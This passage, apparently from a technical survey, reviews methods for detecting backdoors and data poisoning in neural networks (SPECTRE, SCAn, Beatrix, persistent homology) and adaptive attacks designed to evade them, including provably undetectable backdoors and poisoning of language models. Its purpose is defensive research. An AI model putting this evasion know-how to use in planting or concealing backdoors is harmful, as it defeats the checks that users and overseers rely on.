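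But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and the covariance of the whole class includes the poisoned ones. Dividing by that covariance would shrink the direction that should stand out. SPECTRE, developed by Hayase and colleagues, therefore uses a robust estimator. It assumes that clean representations roughly follow a bell curve, drops points too extreme for that curve, and repeats the estimate until no such points remain.

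The number of examples needed for a reliable estimate of this kind grows with the square of the number of coordinates. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 coordinates and only about 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first reduces the representation to the *k* directions of greatest variance. If *k* is too small, this step may discard the poisoned direction, and if *k* is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable.

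SPECTRE also changes the score, because poison can stretch the cloud in several directions at once. If *h*ᵢ is the whitened representation of example *i*, its score is

*τ*ᵢ = *h*ᵢᵀ*Q* *h*ᵢ / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whole class after whitening, *I* is the covariance that clean data alone should have, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives more weight to directions with more excess variance. Setting α to 0 weights all directions equally, while a very large α leaves only the direction with the largest variance, as in the original method. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the direction with the largest variance alone missed 118 of them, while scoring with α = 4 missed none.

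The defender doesn't know *k* or the target class either, so SPECTRE tries each combination and keeps the one with the highest average score. This identified the target class in every attack that worked on more than a third of triggered images.

The main experiments used images of trucks labelled as deer. In the three-pixel attacks, each poisoned image had one of the three pixels, which spread the poison over several directions. Each test image had all three.

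| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. When the attack used 250 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the original method found 103 and SPECTRE found 249. When it used 125, the original method found none and discarded only genuine deer images, which may be why the attack grew stronger. Tran and colleagues removed at least 193 of 250 poisoned images in all their own runs on a similar network, so the method's success seems to depend a good deal on the details of the attack.

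SPECTRE's results depended on robust estimation. In the attack with three pixels and 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 245 of them. It found 119 when Hayase and colleagues whitened with the ordinary covariance, and none when they did not whiten.

SPECTRE also detected clean-label attacks, in which the attacker distorted real images of deer and added a pattern to the corners. In each of three versions of the attack, SPECTRE found all 125 altered images, while the original method found 1, 0 and 28.

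SPECTRE failed for some pairs of classes. When the attacker used three pixels and labelled 125 dogs as cats, it found only one of them, and the new network still had an attack success rate of 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer. SPECTRE still needs a value for ε, and in these experiments it had the true one. Removing more images than were poisoned made little difference to the share of poison caught, so a guess that is somewhat too high should do little harm.

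### SCAn: one group or two

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019; presented at USENIX Security in 2021) introduced SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), which tests whether a class is better described as one group or two. Activation clustering has the same aim, but SCAn measures the split against the normal variation in the network's other classes.

SCAn treats each representation as a sum, *r* = μ + *e*, where μ is the same for every member of a class and *e* varies with factors such as lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that *e* follows the same distribution in every class, which is reasonable for faces because a smile changes one person's photograph in much the same way as another's. The defender estimates *S*, the covariance of *e*, from a small set of clean images.

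SCAn splits each class into two groups, with averages μ₁ and μ₂, much as 2-means does, but takes *S* into account when it measures distance. It then calculates

*J* = Σ [ (*r* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μ) − (*r* − μⱼ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over the examples in the class and μⱼ is the average of the group that contains *r*. Each term is a squared distance in units of normal variation, so *J* measures how much closer the examples are to two averages than to one. Some improvement is inevitable even in a clean class. SCAn therefore compares the classes with each other:

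*J\** = |*J* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the classes' *J* values from their own median. It flags a class if *J\** is above e², or about 7.39.

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 43 classes of German traffic signs, with 1,376 trojaned networks for each kind of attack. Against ordinary attacks, both SCAn and activation clustering could catch 95% of the poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones. They differed when the trigger worked only on images from one class, which the attacker achieved by adding triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. To catch 95% of the classes poisoned this way, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean ones, compared with 0.15% for SCAn. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21.1% and 0%. Tang and colleagues write that spectral signatures also failed against this attack, but they give no numbers.

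SCAn needs some clean data, but in one test 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. With 1% of the dataset as clean data, it began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. More clean data fixed this as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets. Beyond that point the median class is poisoned, but an attack on that scale also damages the network's ordinary accuracy.

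### The methods compared on the same attacks

Qi and colleagues ran all four detectors on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, far fewer than in most of the experiments above. The table gives the share of poisoned images each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in *BadNets* | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
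| Second picture blended faintly over the image | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Trigger that differs from image to image | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Invisible trigger that differs from image to image | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Trigger that works on only one class | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing most of the poisoned images was often not enough to remove the backdoor. Spectral signatures caught 62.9% of the poisoned images in the last attack, yet the trigger still worked 96.4% of the time on the retrained network. After SPECTRE, no attack in the table had a success rate above 7.7%.

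SPECTRE also discarded far fewer clean images than spectral signatures (0.2% compared with about 4.3%), because it removes images only from the class it flags as suspicious. Those rates suggest that both methods were given the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not have. On unpoisoned data, where there was no true number to supply, SPECTRE discarded 1.5% of the images and spectral signatures discarded ten times as many. SPECTRE was clearly the strongest of the four methods against these six attacks, but it detected at most 7% of the poisoned images in two other attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to remove the separation it relies on.

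## Poisoned examples that do not stand apart

Qi and colleagues designed the two attacks that got past SPECTRE to test latent separability. This is the claim that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in the representation, while the examples of any other class form only one. Detectors miss poison if the target class doesn't separate this way, and they discard clean data if another class forms more than one group. The claim about other classes already looks doubtful, because some clean classes in CIFAR-10 form several groups.

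The assumption that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones held up well until 2022. Qi and colleagues plotted the representations for nine published attacks, some with hard-to-see triggers, and the poisoned images were visibly separate in all nine. Whether an attacker can prevent this separation depends on what causes it.

### Two explanations for the separation

One explanation, originally from Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger produces a much stronger signal than the input's other features. A stop sign with a sticker still has the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, which all count against the label "speed limit". To produce that label anyway, the network learns to respond to the sticker strongly enough to outweigh them. Only poisoned images contain the sticker, so this response moves their activations away from those of genuine speed-limit signs.

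The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut. Recognizing traffic signs and spotting a sticker are almost unrelated tasks, and a network can fit the poisoned images using the sticker alone. There is then no particular reason to expect similar activations from the two tasks, even though they lead to the same label.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that triggered images must be separate from clean ones. To be classified as the target class, a triggered image only has to fall on that class's side of the final decision boundary. Ordinary training doesn't reward a gap between triggered images and the class's clean images, so the triggered ones could in principle lie anywhere on that side, including among the clean ones.

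### Who can make the groups overlap

The first attackers to defeat these detectors controlled the network's training. A dishonest contractor like the one in *BadNets* can train the network to give triggered and clean images similar representations as well as the same label. Researchers have built such attacks since 2020, and Qi and colleagues say these attacks make the two groups completely indistinguishable.

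These attacks are a serious problem for someone who buys a finished network. They matter much less to a defender who filters training data with activation clustering or spectral signatures, because that defender trains the network and the attacker supplies only examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) offers some evidence of this difference. It describes a defence that separates poisoned from clean features during training, and tests it on CIFAR-10 against an attack optimized to make those features alike. The attack success rate fell from 80.8% to 1.9%. The paper attributes the resemblance to the attacker's own training objective, and says it mostly disappeared when the defender trained without that objective.

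The data-only attack that had come closest to producing the overlap used a trigger that works on a single class, but SPECTRE still detected it. Qi and colleagues therefore asked whether poisoned data alone could defeat the whole family of detectors.

### Four detectors against two adaptive attacks

In a study posted in 2022 and published in final form in 2023, Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their two adaptive attacks aim to weaken the separation between poisoned and clean examples. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the image, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches. In both attacks, the attacker has no control over training.

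On CIFAR-10, each attack put 150 mislabelled images, about 0.3% of the training set, into the target class. The table gives averages over three runs. When the result changed depending on whether the defender trained on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, Qi and colleagues reported the one that was better for the defence.

| Detector | Adaptive-Blend: poison caught | Clean images removed | Attack success after | Adaptive-Patch: poison caught | Clean images removed | Attack success after |
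|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | – | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0.5% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 94.8% |

On the six ordinary CIFAR-10 attacks in the same study, activation clustering removed up to 7.1% of the clean images and SCAn up to 4.9%.

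Qi and colleagues also measured the separation by computing silhouette scores for the true split between poisoned and clean images. The ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the adaptive ones scored 0.11 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues had suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for suspecting a class, so even a defender who found the true split would have had little reason to suspect the class.

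In a control experiment that used the same patches as Adaptive-Patch but took no measures against separation, SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poisoned examples and SCAn caught 92.0%, so the choice of trigger doesn't explain the result.

The results on the other two datasets are more mixed. Each cell in the table below shows the share of poisoned images caught, then the share of clean images removed. The blending attacks poisoned 0.3% of the data, while the patch attacks poisoned 0.5% of the traffic signs and 1% of the ImageNet subset.

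| Dataset and detector | Ordinary blend | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary patch | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, spectral signatures | 70.9% / 17.8% | 43.0% / 17.9% | 100.0% / 25.2% | 74.4% / 25.4% |
| Traffic signs, activation clustering | 84.8% / 6.9% | 0.0% / 3.5% | 97.7% / 2.3% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, SCAn | 0.0% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 2.3% | 99.2% / 0.5% | 35.6% / 4.6% |
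| Traffic signs, SPECTRE | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset, spectral signatures | 21.4% / 4.4% | 7.1% / 4.4% | 70.2% / 14.4% | 14.9% / 15.0% |
| ImageNet subset, activation clustering | 0.0% / 3.2% | 0.0% / 3.1% | 0.0% / 2.4% | 0.0% / 2.5% |
| ImageNet subset, SCAn | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 2.7% |
| ImageNet subset, SPECTRE | 100.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 100.0% / 9.9% | 0.0% / 1.5% |

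Some of these failures were not caused by the adaptive design. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary attacks on the ImageNet subset, and SPECTRE missed three of the four ordinary attacks on traffic signs. The clearest evidence that the adaptive design helps attacks evade detection comes from cases where a detector found the ordinary attack but missed its adaptive counterpart, as SPECTRE did on the ImageNet subset. Spectral signatures caught 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison among the traffic signs, but discarded a quarter of the clean data to do so. On the ImageNet subset, the method did no better against that attack than removing images at random.

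The overlap makes the attack less effective. Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. The overlap also depends on poisoning few images. With 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, both attacks became much easier to detect, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the attacks need a moderate poisoning rate to succeed.

When Qi and colleagues fitted a flat boundary to the representations using full knowledge of which images were poisoned, it still partly separated the two groups. So the network retains some trace of the poison, but these four detectors can't find it without that information. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method that doesn't rely on separation, reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend at 72.4%.

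### Why a smaller gap hides the poison

The variance that poison adds to a class grows with the square of the distance between the clean and poisoned averages, so the signal behind spectral signatures fades quickly as the groups move together. At ε = 0.05, the distance of about 11σ in the lemma of Tran and colleagues added 5.7σ². A distance of 3σ adds only

0.05 × 0.95 × 9σ² = 0.43σ².

Suppose clean images have a variance of σ² in some direction but only 0.5σ² along the line between the clean and poisoned averages. Including the poisoned images brings the variance along that line to 0.93σ², which is still less than σ². The direction of greatest variance therefore lies elsewhere, and the scores measure something unrelated to the poison.

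Even a defender who knew the right line would have trouble separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones. If both groups follow bell curves with standard deviation σ along that line, removing the 7.5% of the class with the highest scores catches about 77% of the poison. In a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean images, this would leave about 60 poisoned images in place and discard nearly 200 clean ones.

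SPECTRE's whitening can help find the direction along which poisoned and clean examples differ, but it can't separate them if the gap between them is small compared with the variation among clean examples along that direction.

### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues object that even where poisoned examples do stand apart, a detector has no basis for deciding that an attacker put them there. Robust statistics, which inspired spectral signatures and SPECTRE, treats poison as outliers among points from a distribution with known properties, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

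In an example from Khaddaj and colleagues, an attacker pastes hats onto photographs of cats. An identical dataset could arise without an attacker if people happened to photograph many cats in hats. A detector that uses only the data must give the same result for both datasets, so it will be wrong about one of them. The attacker may not need to alter the training data at all. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards the class "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers did the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

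Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Instead of latent separability, some defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples never help the network classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can make this false.

This argument is hard to dispute, but it only rules out detection that makes no assumptions. A defender with a few hundred trusted images has information beyond the suspect dataset, and an attacker who wants a reliable trigger may not accept one that looks like a natural feature.

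Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let *g*(*k*) be how confidently a network gives the training label to images with that feature, averaged over networks trained on exactly *k* other images that have it. The strength of the feature is

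*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of one more such image. Their assumption is that the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in the same number of images. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would itself make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the attacker's.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which other images were in the half. Poisoned images should strongly raise each other's scores, so the detector, which does not use activations, searches for groups of images with large mutual effects and removes the images that turn up most often in those groups.

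The assumption held in seven of the eight attacks tested, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. In the eighth, so many images were poisoned that adding more made no difference once half of them were present, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this.

Without a defence, the networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. Removing the examples the detector flagged raised this to between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one to four percentage points. On one ordinary attack with 1.5% poison, accuracy on triggered images after the defence was 85.1%, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures, 20.2% for SPECTRE and 19.7% for activation clustering. However, an earlier method based on whether groups of examples help the network classify one another did slightly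 better on six of the eight attacks and needed far fewer networks. The eight attacks did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, whereas Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove two theorems about an attacker who trains the network for a client. Both theorems concern "efficient" detectors, meaning programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

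The first theorem covers a client who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient client can find even one input on which the altered and original versions disagree. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. A client who inspects the network's internals might notice the part that checks signatures, so this theorem does not rule out detection by methods that examine them.

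In the second theorem, the client has all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. Even so, no efficient program can tell whether the network has a backdoor that lets the attacker change its answer on any input by slightly altering that input. This result covers any efficient test on activations, because the client can compute activations from the weights and the data.

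The proof applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer. The attacker tampers with the random draw and otherwise follows the same procedure. The proof also assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard to solve even approximately. Several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on the same assumption. A similar result for another type of one-layer network depends on a different hardness assumption.

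Goldwasser and colleagues explain why spectral methods fail in this case. Detecting the backdoor amounts to distinguishing normally distributed samples from samples that cluster around evenly spaced values along one secret direction. If those values are close together, the clustering hardly affects the variance, so the samples don't look unusually spread out in any direction.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive in modern networks, which adjust all their weights during training. A client could also defeat this attack by supplying the random numbers. The theorem concerns a detector that has never seen a triggered input, so it doesn't rule out monitors that check inputs while the model is in use. Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can work out the secret alteration and apply it to other inputs.

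The second theorem doesn't extend to ordinary data poisoning either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The network must learn from those examples a rule for which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it.

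Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was designed to be unlearnable. But the result applies to defenders who have labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs, and a defender looking for an unknown backdoor has none. Without those examples, a defender can miss even an attack that uses no cryptography, such as Adaptive-Blend.

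### Comparing correlations instead of averages

Spectral signatures and SCAn both depend on clean and poisoned examples having different average representations. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Beatrix, a detector that uses differences that remain when the averages are the same. Beatrix checks inputs to a network that the defender didn't train, and needs a small set of clean images from each class.

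Beatrix examines how the channels of a layer vary together, where a channel is the output of one of the layer's pattern-matchers. Suppose two channels have the values 3 and 1 on half of the clean images and 1 and 3 on the rest. On triggered images, both are 3 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. Each channel averages 2 in both groups, so comparing averages can't distinguish them. But the product of the two channels is always 3 on clean images, and either 9 or 1 on triggered ones.

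The table of all such products is called a Gram matrix. If *v* holds the activations of a layer, with one row for each channel and one column for each position in the image, then

*G* = *v* *v*ᵀ.

Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying, which emphasizes the strongest ones. For each entry, it records the median over the clean images of a class and the typical distance from that median. An entry of a new image counts as abnormal if it is more than ten times that distance from the median. The image's score is the excess averaged over all entries, and the defender can set the alarm threshold so that, for example, 5% of clean images exceed it.

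The main test of Beatrix used triggers that differ from image to image, produced by a generator that the attacker trained together with the network. Beatrix identified the target classes of networks trained on German traffic signs with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for SCAn and 11.1% for activation clustering. When judging individual inputs, half of which carried a trigger, it had an F1 score of 99.8% on traffic signs and 97.2% on CIFAR-10. Beatrix had 30 clean images per class, but could still identify the target class with eight. Against ordinary fixed triggers, it was barely better than SCAn at finding target classes, with 96.8% compared with 96.2%.

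Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about Beatrix, controls the training, and tries to make the Gram matrices of triggered and clean images match. The table shows this attack on CIFAR-10 at three strengths.

| Effort to evade Beatrix | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
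| Moderate | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Strong | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

Ma and colleagues stress that the strong version ruins the network's accuracy, which a buyer would notice. The moderate version is more worrying because it lowers clean accuracy by about three percentage points relative to the weak one, and Beatrix misses nearly half of the triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate. Attackers who do not control training have since evaded Beatrix too. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack, the target class had an anomaly score of 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on 100 classes of ImageNet, far below the alarm threshold of 7.39.

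### Newer detectors on the same attacks

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch have become standard tests for new detectors. One such detector, TED, ranks how close an input's activations are to those of its predicted class at each layer. A triggered stop sign should start out close to other stop signs and only later approach the speed-limit signs. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *TED-LaST* that both adaptive attacks evaded TED. They improved it by making more use of the class labels and giving more weight to the most informative layers. Against every adaptive attack they tried, including stronger ones of their own, the new version had precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85%. Poisoned and clean images had merged at the layers that older detectors examined, but their activations still differed in how they changed across the layers before that.

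Combining old detectors is less promising if they share an assumption. Tamang averaged the scores from spectral signatures and activation clustering. On chest X-rays, the combination had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.996, compared with 0.894 to 0.986 for spectral signatures alone. But on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, where each method had failed on its own, the combination did no better than spectral signatures alone.

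Published results for the older methods also conflict. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with classes of unequal size, reports that spectral signatures caught 83.6% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend and 85.9% in Adaptive-Patch, while activation clustering caught 88.0% and 91.7%. In their main test on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues had found that spectral signatures caught at most 13.3% and activation clustering caught none. A higher poisoning rate, which makes both attacks easier to detect, could explain much of the difference, and so could different thresholds. On Narcissus, a clean-label attack also tested in *RPP*, spectral signatures caught only 12.1% and activation clustering 9.3%. ASSET, a newer detector in the same comparison, caught 92.1% of Narcissus but only 55.7% of Adaptive-Patch, where it also discarded 21.3% of the clean data.

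*SCR*, published in November 2026, has the strongest results so far. It compares the suspect data with a small clean set. On three datasets, it caught at least 98% of the poison in every attack, with average false alarms below 2% on each dataset, while every rival failed on at least one attack per dataset. Its advantage on Adaptive-Blend was mainly in false alarms, at 0.30% compared with 33.43% for a detector called AGPD. At those rates, SCR would discard 150 of every 50,000 clean images and AGPD about 16,700. SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned copies of the three datasets. However, Adaptive-Blend was designed to evade the detectors of 2022, and its designers could not have taken SCR into account.

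## Persistent homology: loops in the correlations between neurons

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned images in the training set, so someone who has only downloaded the finished network can't use them. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is meant for that situation, and treats neurons, rather than images, as the points. Two neurons are close together if their activations rise and fall on the same inputs. The idea comes from the neuroscience saying "neurons that fire together wire together", and the hope is that a backdoor changes which neurons fire together.

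### From correlations to a persistence diagram

The defender runs *n* inputs through the network and records every neuron's activation on each, so that each neuron has a list of *n* numbers. For each pair of neurons *i* and *j*, the defender calculates the correlation ρᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one rises as the other falls. The distance between the neurons is

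*d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − ρᵢⱼ.

Two neurons can be close by this measure even if they are many layers apart and have no direct connection.

The defender then raises a threshold *t* from zero, drawing a line between two neurons once *t* reaches the distance between them and filling in each triangle once it has all three sides. Each neuron starts as its own cluster, and a cluster vanishes when a line joins it to another. A loop appears when lines form a ring around a hole, and vanishes when triangles cover the hole.

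Persistent homology records the threshold at which each cluster or loop appears (its birth) and the threshold at which it vanishes (its death). A persistence diagram plots each of these features as a dot, with birth as the first coordinate and death as the second. The difference between the two is the feature's persistence. Short-lived loops are often noise, so researchers are mostly interested in the long-lived ones.

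For example, take four independent signals with the same variance σ², arranged in a ring, and four neurons that each add two neighbouring signals:

*A* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, *B* = *s*₂ + *s*₃, *C* = *s*₃ + *s*₄, *D* = *s*₄ + *s*₁.

Each neuron has variance 2σ². *A* and *B* share *s*₂, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is 0.5. *A* and *C* share nothing, so their correlation is 0. Neighbours are therefore 0.5 apart and opposites are 1.0 apart.

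The four sides of a square appear first, all at *t* = 0.5. The four clusters merge into one, so three of them vanish, and a loop forms around the empty middle. At *t* = 1.0 the two diagonals appear and complete triangles that cover the hole. The diagram therefore contains one loop, at (0.5, 1.0), with a persistence of 0.5.

Suppose instead that each neuron adds one signal shared by all four and one of its own. Every pair then correlates at 0.5, so the diagonals appear at the same time as the sides and no hole forms. The clusters merge at 0.5 in both cases, so only the loop distinguishes a ring from a clump.

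The example also shows how a loop could reveal a backdoor. Suppose *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are in successive layers, and *D* combines *s*₄ with a fifth signal instead of *s*₁. *D* then shares no signal with *A*, so the lines at 0.5 form an open chain. The ring closes only if a neuron in the last layer shares a signal with one in the first. Zheng and colleagues call such a link a short cut, and claim that backdoors create them.

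### Long loops in trojaned networks

They reason that a trigger is often a small local pattern, which neurons near the input can recognize, and that a trojaned network's output depends heavily on whether the trigger is present. Some neurons near the output should therefore be active whenever certain neurons near the input are.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned copies of ResNet18, a widely used image network, on MNIST's handwritten digits. They ran the same mixture of clean and triggered images through all 140. In the trojaned networks, clusters merged at lower thresholds on average, meaning the neurons were more strongly correlated. The most persistent loop also lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. The most persistent loops in trojaned networks often contained a link between a shallow and a deep layer, which was rare in clean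 networks.

Using only triggered images, Zheng and colleagues also measured how many layers each link crossed. The top 1,000 links that merged clusters were longer on average in trojaned networks (p ≤ 0.001). For loops, they averaged the length of the longest link in each of the 500 most persistent. The difference was again significant, but less clearly (p = 0.017), and only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had notably long links. A detector that relied on long links alone would probably miss most of the others.

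These experiments describe a known backdoor. A clean network is not trained to respond to the trigger, so part of the difference between the networks may be the backdoor's response to it. A defender without the trigger would not see that part.

### What the two theorems establish

Zheng and colleagues also prove two results. The first compares two tiny networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons that are either on or off. One network fits a clean dataset and the other fits a poisoned version of it. On the same inputs, the clean network's neurons fall into two groups, with identical behavior within each group, so there is no loop. In the trojaned network, all eight neurons form a loop under ordinary correlation, which appears at about 0.42 and vanishes at about 1.33.

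The theorem states that the bottleneck distance between the two loop diagrams is at least 0.9. This distance is the largest shift in either coordinate when each dot in one diagram is paired with a dot in the other, or with the nearest point on the diagonal (where birth equals death). The 0.9 seems to be the loop's full persistence of 0.91, but moving its dot to the diagonal shifts each coordinate by only half that, so the distance should be about 0.46. The diagrams still differ, and the theorem shows that a backdoor can create a loop. It doesn't show that backdoors usually do, or that clean networks usually lack loops. Zheng and colleagues say that the example need not resemble real trojaned data.

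The second theorem concerns sample size. With enough independent inputs, the estimated diagram of every network tested is within ε of its true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For *N* networks with at most *m* neurons each, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ 16*R*⁶(ln *N* + 2 ln *m* + ln(1/δ)) / (*r*⁴ε²)

inputs per network, where *R* and *r* are bounds on the size of the activation products used to calculate the correlations. The proof relies on a known stability result, by which the diagram can't move further than the largest error in any single correlation. With *R* and *r* both set to 1, one network of 1,496 neurons, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 28,000 inputs.

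This makes it less likely that a difference measured on many inputs is a sampling accident. But the theorem is not about backdoors, and the "true" diagram depends on the kind of input the defender uses. More clean images give a more accurate diagram for clean images, but that diagram may or may not reflect a dormant backdoor.

### A detector that sees only clean images

The practical version of the method starts with a few clean images. It makes many copies of each, changes one randomly chosen pixel, or a small patch, in every copy, and computes the correlations from the network's activations on these copies. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their MNIST comparison this way, the average merging threshold and the maximum loop persistence still differed significantly between clean and trojaned networks. One plausible reason is that small local changes partly activate the neurons that respond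 to a small trigger. If so, the method may do worse against triggers that cover the whole image.

The detector reduces each diagram to 12 numbers, including those two, and gives them to a small neural network trained on other models labelled clean or trojaned. It can detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger, but it needs those labelled models. The tests used 80% of each collection for training and the rest for testing. Apart from the TrojAI ones, the collections held between 111 and 140 networks. Within each collection, all the networks had the same design and task, and all the trojaned networks had triggers of the same shape, except those with the clean-label attack. The results don't show whether the detector would recognize a very different kind of trigger.

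Zheng and colleagues compared it with four other methods. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger. DFTND compares the network's internal response to a clean image with its response to an adversarially altered one. ULP optimizes a set of artificial images so that clean and trojaned networks respond to them differently. The fourth, a baseline built for the comparison, uses simple summaries of the correlation matrix without topology. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over five runs.

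| Models | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | ULP | Correlations only | Persistent homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
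| TrojAI, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | – | 0.87 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | – | 0.69 |

The comparison with plain correlations is the most informative, because both methods start from the same matrix. Topology clearly improves on plain correlations in the first four rows, but not against the clean-label attack, where the simple summaries already separated the models perfectly. The test sets outside TrojAI were small, with 22 to 28 networks per run, so modest differences between scores mean little.

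Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage in the first four rows because it looks for a pattern that sends images of every class to the target, and these triggers worked on only one class. That doesn't explain its poor results on the TrojAI models, whose triggers worked on all classes.

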